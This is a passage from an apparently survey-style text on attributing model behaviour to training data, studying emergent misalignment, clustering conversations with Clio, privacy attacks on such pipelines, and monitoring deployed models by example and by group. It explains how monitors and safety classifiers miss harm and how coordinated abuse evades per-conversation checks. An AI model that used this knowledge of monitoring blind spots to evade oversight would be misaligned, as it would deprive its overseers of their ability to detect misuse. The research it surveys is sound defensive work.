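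Datamodels also showed that some predictions depend on few training examples. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for about half of a sample of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make networks misclassify the test image.

### TRAK

Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, needs between a few and about a hundred models. It has five steps:

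1. Treat the network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Each example is then represented by its gradient, which lists how much the output changes with each parameter.
2. Multiply the gradients by a random matrix to shrink them from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This approximately preserves the dot products between them.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
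4. Repeat with several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and combine the results.
5. Set small scores to zero, if this improves the predictions.

For one network, step 3 gives training example $i$ the score

$$\tau_i(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi(x)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shrunken gradients of the test input and the training example, $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for example $i$. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ does the job of the Hessian. It matters a great deal: on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, leaving it out reduced the method's accuracy score from 0.50 to 0.06.

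That score is the *linear datamodeling score*. The researchers train networks on 100 random halves of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each half, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the networks' actual outputs. They do this for each test input separately and average the correlations. The results, with the number of trained models in brackets where it was reported, were:

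| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.27 (20) | 0.20 (5,000) | 0.04 (1) |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.19 (100) | 0.14 (30,000) | 0.04 (20) |
| Matching questions to answers, with BERT | 0.42 (10) | 0.34 (20,000) | 0.11 (1) |

TRAK clearly scores better when computation is limited, although datamodels can overtake it with enough training runs. All these scores are low compared with the 0.99 correlation that Ilyas and colleagues report. They used many more networks, and their figure pools easy and difficult test images, so differences between images contribute to the correlation. The datamodeling score measures only how well a method ranks different training sets for the same image.

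Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on a group of inputs. They fine-tuned a language model on short texts and chose 50 factual questions that it had learned to answer. When they removed the texts that TRAK rated most important for those questions and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 34%. It fell by only 12% when they instead removed the texts that stated the facts, and by 10% when they removed those with the most similar wording. Searching for training data that looks relevant can therefore miss much of the data that produced a behaviour.

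*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a newer method, predicts the effect of removing a small share of the training data almost perfectly. It differentiates through the entire training run to find how the final output responds to the weight of each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative the metagradient and points out that a single one predicts the effect of removing any subset. An analyst could therefore compute just one for the average behaviour over a population. MAGIC's datamodeling score was close to 1 when 1% of the data was removed, while the older methods often scored below 0.4. Its score was somewhat lower at 20%, where individual effects are less additive. The result at 1% suggests that the older methods failed on small random groups mainly because they estimated the individual effects badly.

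### Comparing two training procedures

A datamodel describes a test input by the training examples it depends on, and these descriptions are comparable across any two models with the same training set. ModelDiff, which Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, introduced, uses them to find subpopulations that two training procedures treat differently:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test input under each procedure, and scale each one to length 1.
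2. From each input's datamodel under procedure A, subtract the part that points in the same direction as its datamodel under B.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the remainders, to find combinations of training examples that matter repeatedly under A but not under B.
4. For each combination, collect the test inputs whose remainders match it best.
5. Look at these inputs, guess what they share, add that feature to other inputs and measure how both kinds of model respond.

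To illustrate step 2, suppose there are only two training images, a spider on a wall and a spider in a web. If a test image has weights (0.8, 0.6) under A and (1, 0) under B, the remainder is (0, 0.6), which reflects only the dependence on the web.

Shah and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. One subpopulation that ModelDiff found consisted of salamanders with yellow polka dots. When the researchers overlaid such dots on other images, average confidence in "salamander" rose by 14 percentage points in the models trained with augmentation and by 2 points in the others. Another subpopulation suggested testing spider webs, which also affected the augmented models much more. The more accurate models thus relied more on these two shortcuts.

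ModelDiff found similar subpopulations when restricted to inputs on which the two kinds of model gave the same answers, where comparing outputs could not have found anything. A person still has to recognise the shared feature, but step 5 has a good chance of exposing a wrong guess. Computing the datamodels was originally the most computationally demanding part, and Park and colleagues recovered the spider-web result using TRAK with about a hundredth of the computation.

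### Which bad advice makes a language model misbehave

Recent work on language models has focused on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This behaviour suits group-level attribution because it appears across many prompts and no single training example causes it.

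In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, and a judge model scored the answers. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. To define the behaviour for the influence calculation, they compared each answer's score with the average for the same question. This focuses the calculation on what separates harmful answers from harmless ones, rather than on features that all answers share, such as being in English.

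They checked the scores by removing a fifth of the examples and retraining, with 12 runs per condition:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contain information that the classifier's harmfulness ratings miss. But training on only the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model. The least influential fifth also taught the model less of the bad career advice itself, which may explain part of why it taught less general misbehaviour. Influence scores computed on one model worked less well for choosing another model's training data, so a developer can't rely on a ranking from a different model.

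To explain the behaviour, someone still has to work out what the highest-ranked examples have in common, and the most influential fifth contains 1,180 examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) choose a concept first. They replace $F$ in the influence formula with the activation of a concept direction, such as one for "evil", and calculate which training examples strengthen it. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets, each half benign and half bad, by removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining. On all four datasets, their method had a larger effect on how evil the model's answers were than ordinary influence functions did, and it took about the same amount of computation.

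In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined the pretraining text from which models first learn about villains. Using sparse autoencoders on four open models, they found latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became stronger during misalignment training. Artificially activating a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. However, the topic of a text was not enough to produce misalignment, and the structure or phrasing of the responses was also important.

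### Predicting the effect of a dataset with persona vectors

All the methods so far need gradients or repeated training. A *persona vector* takes much less compute to forecast the effect of a whole dataset before any training on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the difference between a model's mean activations in two groups of responses, such as evil and ordinary ones.

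Let $v$ be the persona vector, $y_i$ the response to prompt $x_i$ in the training data, and $y_i'$ the response that the model currently gives to the same prompt. If $a(x,y)$ is the model's activation on a prompt and response, the dataset's average shift along the vector is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v^{\top}\bigl[a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\bigr].$$

A large positive value predicts that training on the dataset will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the average projection of the model's own responses is important. Suppose the responses in a collection of crime stories have an average projection of 3.0 on the "evil" vector, and the model's own crime stories average 2.9. The shift is only 0.1, because the model already writes this way. If a collection of medical advice also averages 3.0 but the model's own advice averages 0.2, the shift is 2.8, which is a good reason to inspect the data.

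The formula for a single example comes from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, which used it to identify training data that would give a model a particular trait. Kowal and colleagues show that it approximates their concept version of the influence function if we ignore the Hessian and assume that a change learned on a training input carries over directly to the test inputs, which are both strong simplifications. The formula still performed about as well as ordinary influence functions in many of their tests. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. Leaving out the model's own responses reduced the time to 57 seconds, but that version gives high scores to data like the crime stories.

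The average shift can hide a small group of bad examples, just as an average attribution can. Sorting the examples by their individual shifts would reveal such a group with almost no extra computation.

### Why group effects need not add up

Nearly all these methods score examples individually and add up the scores. This fails when examples are redundant. Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach a model a habit that raises some measure of its behaviour by 10 points. Removing one document changes nothing, but removing both lowers the measure by 10 points. A method that considers small changes to the full training set gives each document a score near zero, so it predicts that removing both would have almost no effect.

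Adding up the effects of removing each example overstates the effect of removing the whole group when the examples work only in combination. Park and colleagues describe a model that can name the country with the largest pyramid because one text places the pyramid in Giza and another places Giza in Egypt. Removing either text could lose the answer. If removing each text alone lowers the model's score by 10 points, the sum is 20, but removing both still lowers the score by only 10.

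Datamodels handle the redundant pair better. Half of the random training sets that lack one document also lack the other, so the regression gives each a weight of about 5, and the total is correct. If there are ten copies, each one makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in one of 512 random halves of the data. Each weight is then about 0.02, and the ten add up to 0.2 instead of 10. Training on random tenths would give a total of about 39, which is far too high. Ilyas and colleagues found that the best subset size depended on the kind of removal they wanted to predict.

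Redundancy on this scale occurs in real data. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. If the examples' effects added up, leaving out 95% would have removed most of the misalignment. Combinations also matter in practice. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same training examples can have little effect alone but a strong effect alongside other data.

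Some methods try to model these interactions. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) measures the joint effect of pairs of examples directly and trains a model to predict it as

$$I(z_1, z_2) = I(z_1) + r_{12}\, I(z_2),$$

where $I$ is the influence of an example or a pair, and $r_{12}$ depends on how the two examples are related. For exact duplicates that help the model once, $r_{12}$ would be close to 0, and for unrelated examples it would be close to 1.

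Redundant examples often resemble one another, so an analyst can cluster the training data and remove whole clusters at a time. Examples that affect the behaviour only in combination may have nothing visible in common, so clustering may not group them together. Testing every pair instead would mean testing about 17 million pairs for the 5,900 pieces of career advice alone.

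## Clustering and summarising conversations

Training-data attribution starts with a behaviour that a developer has already noticed. Developers can find behaviours they weren't looking for by studying a deployed model's conversations, but people send popular models millions of messages a day, and many contain private information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two systems that use language models to do most of the reading. Clio groups similar conversations from many users, and hierarchical summarisation usually combines the activity of a single user.

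### One conversation in Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that turns a sample of conversations into a map of named clusters. An invented conversation illustrates each step. Dana, a night nurse at St Brannoc's hospital, tells the model that a patient is still in pain after a hip operation despite taking paracetamol. She asks how much ibuprofen she can add, and the model recommends a dangerous dose.

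Clio first extracts *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code computes some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model reads the conversation and answers a written question, such as what the user's overall request is. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details. For Dana's conversation, the answer might be "to advise on adding a second painkiller for a patient after surgery". This leaves out Dana's name and hospital, as intended, but also her job and the dangerous dose, because the question was only about her request.

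An embedding model then turns this summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups similar vectors into clusters. Dana's conversation joins a cluster with other questions about medicines. Large samples can have thousands of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact numbers secret, because people planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

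To name the cluster, a larger model reads 50 random summaries from it and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre, so that the name captures what is distinctive. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, such as "Advise on combining medicines and choosing doses".

Nobody can take in thousands of names at once, so Clio builds a hierarchy:

1. Embed the names and descriptions of the clusters, and use k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40.
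2. Have a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood.
3. Have it merge duplicate proposals from different neighbourhoods.
4. Assign each cluster to the category that fits best.
5. Rename each category to match the clusters it received, and repeat the process for the next level.

If there are $L$ levels, with $n_{\text{base}}$ clusters at the bottom and $n_{\text{top}}$ at the top, Clio aims for a constant ratio between the sizes of successive levels:

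$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)} .$$

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio between levels is $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 0.1$, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. Dana's cluster might go into "Explain medicines and treatments" and then into "Provide health information".

Finally, Clio uses UMAP, the algorithm behind activation atlases, to place the clusters on a flat map. The map is only for browsing and doesn't affect the clusters. Analysts can colour it by another facet, such as language or a "concern" score from 1 to 5 that a model gives each conversation. Colouring the map might have drawn attention to Dana's cluster if one of the facets had been whether the model gave unsafe medical advice.

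### How well Clio recovers known topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages. They chose 20 broad topics, and Claude generated subtopics and then chats about them. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the topics. The researchers then had it assign each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was similar across languages, from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

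The test was easier than Clio's normal work, where nobody supplies the top-level categories. Clio also built its own hierarchy for the same chats, and the researchers judged that hierarchy by inspection. Most of the categories were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Accuracy fell to 84% on a separate set of 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful or unethical subjects, even with the categories supplied. This figure is more relevant to safety work. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably affected both the summaries and the quality of the test chats.

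Anthropic staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests when the conversation was long. In a review of 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

All of these tests concern the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the original study did not validate. The closest evidence is for the concern score, where the model's scores on the same 200 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters. That is good enough for deciding which clusters to look at first, but it doesn't show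 that Clio could count dangerous answers about painkillers correctly.

### Four layers of privacy

Clio has four safeguards to keep private information out of the results that analysts see:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts. A cluster of 500 conversations from one account would fail this test.
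3. The model that names the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model, the auditor, rates every cluster name and description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to measure how much private information remained at different stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. It gave a rating of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The researchers had made the unsafe test examples by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into safe descriptions.

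A cluster description can reveal private information without containing names or places. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that processed synthetic medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the sample. With Claude models in the pipeline, the attacker identified the target's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. Tests with four families of models produced 163 clusters whose descriptions gave away the target's illness. Clio's auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top rating of 5, often because they contained no names or places. This follows from its instructions, which say that a description of someone's severe suicidal thoughts deserves a 5 because it identifies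 nobody.

The attack was less effective on larger samples. With 100,000 real chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the illness of about 2% of the targets when Clio used Claude models. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because the attacker's conversations would have to fall in an unannounced period and be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed, but they worked only from the clusters and public information, so their audit doesn't settle how serious the attack is. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will also hide more of the less common uses.

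When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the audit. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Clio has helped to uncover coordinated spam this way. The privacy results above therefore don't apply to these misuse searches, which can also show clusters that a research run would discard.

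### Summarising one user's activity

Some misuse is visible only across many interactions by the same user. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers with thousands of false clicks. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's two-stage solution.

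An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, so a model first summarises each one in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. For example, 200 interactions of 100,000 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once, but 200 summaries of 300 tokens each come to only 60,000.

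The report describes the kinds of use and any potential harm, and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person should review the case. If the reviewer agrees that the report points to a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

The instructions specify known harms but also tell the model to flag other clearly harmful behaviour. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the specification did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

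Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, from both real use and internal tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues describe the reports on users as highly reliable but give no comparable figures. The review procedure is better at finding false alarms than missed harm, because reviewers read the original interactions only when a report looks suspicious. The second stage also can't recover an incriminating detail that the first stage leaves out.

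### What each step can lose

Clio can reveal unexpected answers to the facet questions an analyst chooses, but it cannot reveal what those questions don't cover. A question about the user's request, for example, cannot reveal that Dana got a dangerous answer. To find such answers, an analyst could add one facet for whether the user claims medical training and another for whether the model recommends an unsafe dose, but somebody would first have to suspect the problem.

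A badly worded question can also create a pattern that isn't there. In Anthropic's example, a model asked for every user's attitude to running might answer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is a sedentary hobby. Similarly, a model asked what the assistant did wrong will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic recommends allowing answers such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

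Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot programme that was affected by such errors. Three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual and creative. Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading. The researchers could not have confirmed this because they had no access to the Claude conversations.

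The summary removes more information. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each conversation belongs to only one cluster. If Dana had also asked for help with a long cover letter, her conversation might have ended up in the cluster for job applications.

Two clustering runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small changes in how the model words its summaries can split a topic across several clusters. The cluster "Advise on combining medicines" could therefore shrink by a third from one month to the next without any change in what people ask.

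A standard measure of cluster quality can favour a number of clusters that hides differences users care about. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) clustered 126 configurations of software-writing agents using records of their work. The silhouette score was higher with four clusters (0.40) than with five (0.32). But using four clusters put agents that located the relevant code before editing it together with agents that alternated between edits and tests. The researchers chose five because that difference mattered to people who use the agents.

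Broad names can hide subgroups even when the clusters are good. Suppose 2% of the conversations in a large cluster about medicines are about drugging someone without their knowledge. The chance that none of these conversations is among the 50 summaries given to the naming model is $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$. If one or two are included, they will probably not affect the name, since the model's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Names higher up the hierarchy are even broader.

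A cluster's name can also sound worse than its typical conversation. Clio's instructions encourage specific descriptions of harm, and its instructions for building the hierarchy slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes real harm harder to overlook, but according to Anthropic, agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence".

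Anthropic therefore recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published study of ChatGPT use uses five classifiers to assign predefined labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels make counts easier to compare over time, but they cannot identify uses that aren't on the list.

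### Formal privacy guarantees and their cost

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. *Differential privacy* instead limits mathematically how much any one conversation can affect the published result. A randomised method $M$ has this property, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one conversation, and any set $E$ of possible results,

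$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta .$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular conversation was in the data. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, including that conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline with this guarantee. It adds random noise when computing cluster centres and sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model labels each one with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The pipeline adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's summary from only the most frequent keywords. Dana's cluster might become "medication, dosage, pain", and no text from her conversation would reach the model that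 writes the summary.

Clio's code was not public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version, Simple-Clio, for comparison. They ran both pipelines on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. They also showed a language model individual conversations with a summary from each pipeline and asked which was better. The total $\varepsilon$ below adds up the amounts for choosing the keyword list, clustering, counting keywords and estimating cluster sizes:

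| Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics covered | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | not reported |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Strengthening the guarantee sharply reduced coverage, with the number of clusters falling from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee, since $e^5 \approx 148$, and $e^{17}$ is about 24 million. The guarantee applies to single conversations, so someone who contributes many has less protection.

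The judge's preference for Urania is consistent with the loss of coverage, because a judge that sees one conversation and two summaries cannot detect which topics are missing from the whole collection. When a model scored each summary separately for how well it described the original conversation, both pipelines averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Cluster summaries evidently describe individual conversations poorly, with or without noise.

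Urania gave more protection than Clio against Annamalai and colleagues' attack. One version of the attack guessed only when it found an illness in the target's cluster. Against Clio, its guesses were right every time. Against Urania, they were right 15% to 51% of the time with $\varepsilon = 25$ and 58% to 100% of the time with $\varepsilon = 50$, depending on the models in the pipeline.

### Finding behaviours in agent transcripts

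Privacy is less of an obstacle when developers study test runs of their own agents, because they can read every transcript. The main problem is length, since a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (*Analyzing long agent transcripts*).

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search such transcripts for unexpected behaviour and faults in the tests. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to do this in minutes. The newer version, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, can investigate a whole collection of runs. It queries the runs' recorded details, such as their scores, and uses a model to read individual transcripts. Its report cites the runs behind each claim, so a developer can check a surprising claim directly, which the outside researchers who used Clio could not do.

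In one investigation, Docent found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was trying to use software packages missing from the test environment of InterCode, a benchmark for agents. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%, according to *Introducing Docent*. This improvement is strong evidence that the missing packages had caused some of the failures.

Another investigation compared the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex with its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, where the newer model scored 6.5 percentage points lower. A write-up on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the drop to time-outs, whose rate was 49% for the newer model and 29% for the older one. This explanation is plausible, but repeating the test with a longer time limit would check it more directly.

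*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* tries to avoid the limits of a fixed facet question. It splits each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its replies, and has another model list 10 to 20 notable features of each part. In Dana's case, the lists might include her claim to be a nurse and the unusually high dose, even if nobody had thought to ask about either. The model making the lists would still have to identify the dose as unusual.

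## Monitoring a deployed model by group and by example

Developers can monitor a deployed model by example or by group. A per-example monitor scores each request or reply and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To monitor by group, a developer looks for new or suspicious clusters of conversations, or tracks how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic uses both approaches, which differ in how much computation and human attention they need, how quickly they work and what they can detect.

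### Compute and human attention

Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises 8,000 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Only one alarm in 126 is correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 4,200 people working eight hours a day.

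Clustering the same conversations with a system like Clio gives reviewers several thousand clusters to review instead. Reading the descriptions of 5,000 clusters, at two minutes each, takes about 21 people one day. However, each cluster contains 200,000 conversations on average, and the reviewers see only a short description of it.

Clio's clustering mainly saves human attention. It saves much less computation, because a language model still has to read every conversation in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, running it on a billion conversations a day would cost about $488,000 a day, or $178 million a year. A grader built on an equally small model would also read each conversation once, and would probably cost about as much.

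Sampling saves computation. Running Clio on a random million of the billion conversations costs $488. If 1% of all conversations are about medicines, a sample of that size measures the share to within about 0.02 percentage points, however much traffic the service has. A developer who only wants to know a rate can also run a per-example monitor on a sample, but the monitor can't block replies outside the sample.

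Per-example monitors can also use much less computation than a language model that reads everything. Some use the activations that the deployed model already computes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe the computation that such monitors add as negligible.

Another option is a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute selects what a language model reads. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built one to detect eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships. A simple classifier scores an embedding of each reply, and a language model judges only the likely cases. Without the classifier, the judge needs three calls per behaviour, or 24 per reply.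 On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifier removed 97.1% of the calls. At that rate, a billion replies would need about 700 million calls instead of 24 billion.

A developer can combine the approaches by clustering the alarms. At Clio's 2024 prices, sorting a million alarms into groups costs about $488. If 50,000 of them are requests for help with job applications, a reviewer can read a sample and deal with the whole group at once.

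### Speed

A per-example monitor can act before any harm occurs. A text classifier can check a request before the model answers, and an activation monitor finishes before the first token of the reply. One alarm is enough to block a reply, even if nobody has made such a request before.

Automatic blocking needs no reviewers, but each false alarm blocks a harmless conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checks a billion harmless conversations a day would block a million of them. A developer might accept that rate for a monitor that only queues conversations for review, but not for one that blocks them.

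Clio works on stored conversations, so it can't stop the conversations it analyses. Several similar conversations have to accumulate before they form a cluster, and a person then has to notice the cluster and investigate it. Tamkin and colleagues say this makes Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic doesn't ban or restrict accounts automatically because of a cluster, since some of the users in it may have done nothing wrong.

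### Hospital models

Monitoring by group can reveal faults that barely affect a model's overall accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues showed this in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), using a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. They trained the model on earlier records and simulated its deployment on later ones.

Lundberg and colleagues divided the model's error on each procedure among the features, rather than dividing the prediction as SHAP normally does. A feature's value is negative if it made the prediction more accurate and positive if it made the prediction worse. They then averaged each feature's values over procedures close together in time and plotted the averages.

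To test the method, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the simulated deployment. The swap was invisible in a plot of the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 changed sharply. The plot for general anaesthesia also had an unplanned spike, which they traced to a temporary fault in the hospital's data. The plot for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, drifted upwards as the feature became less helpful.

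The overall error can hide what happens in a small group, just as an average attribution can. If a hospital has 50 equally busy operating rooms and a fault doubles the error in two of them, the overall error rises by 4%, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

The method depends on knowing the correct answer. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a chatbot's developer rarely finds out whether a piece of advice hurt someone. If the developer uses a grader's verdict instead, the results will include the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. Someone also has to watch a separate plot for every feature, and with hundreds of features some plots will jump by chance.

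### Abuse spread over many accounts

Some abuse is visible only when many conversations are compared. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together in violation of the rules, and removed them.

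If 300 accounts each make ten such requests, no account looks unusual, but together they produce 3,000 conversations on one narrow topic. Even a perfect classifier of single conversations would not flag any of them, because each one is permitted.

In a second case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third case, unusual traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of the schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

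Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections, when it didn't know what kinds of misuse to expect. Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the activity Anthropic removed involved ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

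These cases show that clustering can find coordinated abuse, but not how reliably, because nobody knows how many other schemes were in the same traffic. Anthropic might also have found some of the accounts without clustering, for example by looking for accounts created in bulk.

### Checking the classifiers

Clusters can also show where a per-example monitor makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues grouped a random sample of conversations into clusters. For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged with the average concern score, the 1-to-5 rating that a language model gives each conversation. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in concern account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. They then looked at clusters where the two measures disagreed.

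Some clusters had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Other clusters had many flags but low concern scores. They included requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV contains the kind of personal information that also appears in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless security-related programming questions and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons.

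This kind of audit is useful because it finds a whole class of errors at once. Someone would have to read many random unflagged conversations to discover that translations are a weak point. Once developers know about the weakness, they can collect examples and retrain the classifier.

The figures of 60% and 31% are inexact measures of how much harm the classifiers catch, because some conversations in those clusters may have been acceptable and the model may have refused some of the others. More importantly, the researchers treated the concern score as correct, although it came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that model and the classifiers overlook the same kind of harm, a cluster of such conversations will have a low concern score and few flags, so comparing the two will not reveal the harm.

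### Forecasting rates before release

OpenAI has developed a method that grades single replies but uses the results to describe a population. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave before anyone outside the company uses it:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
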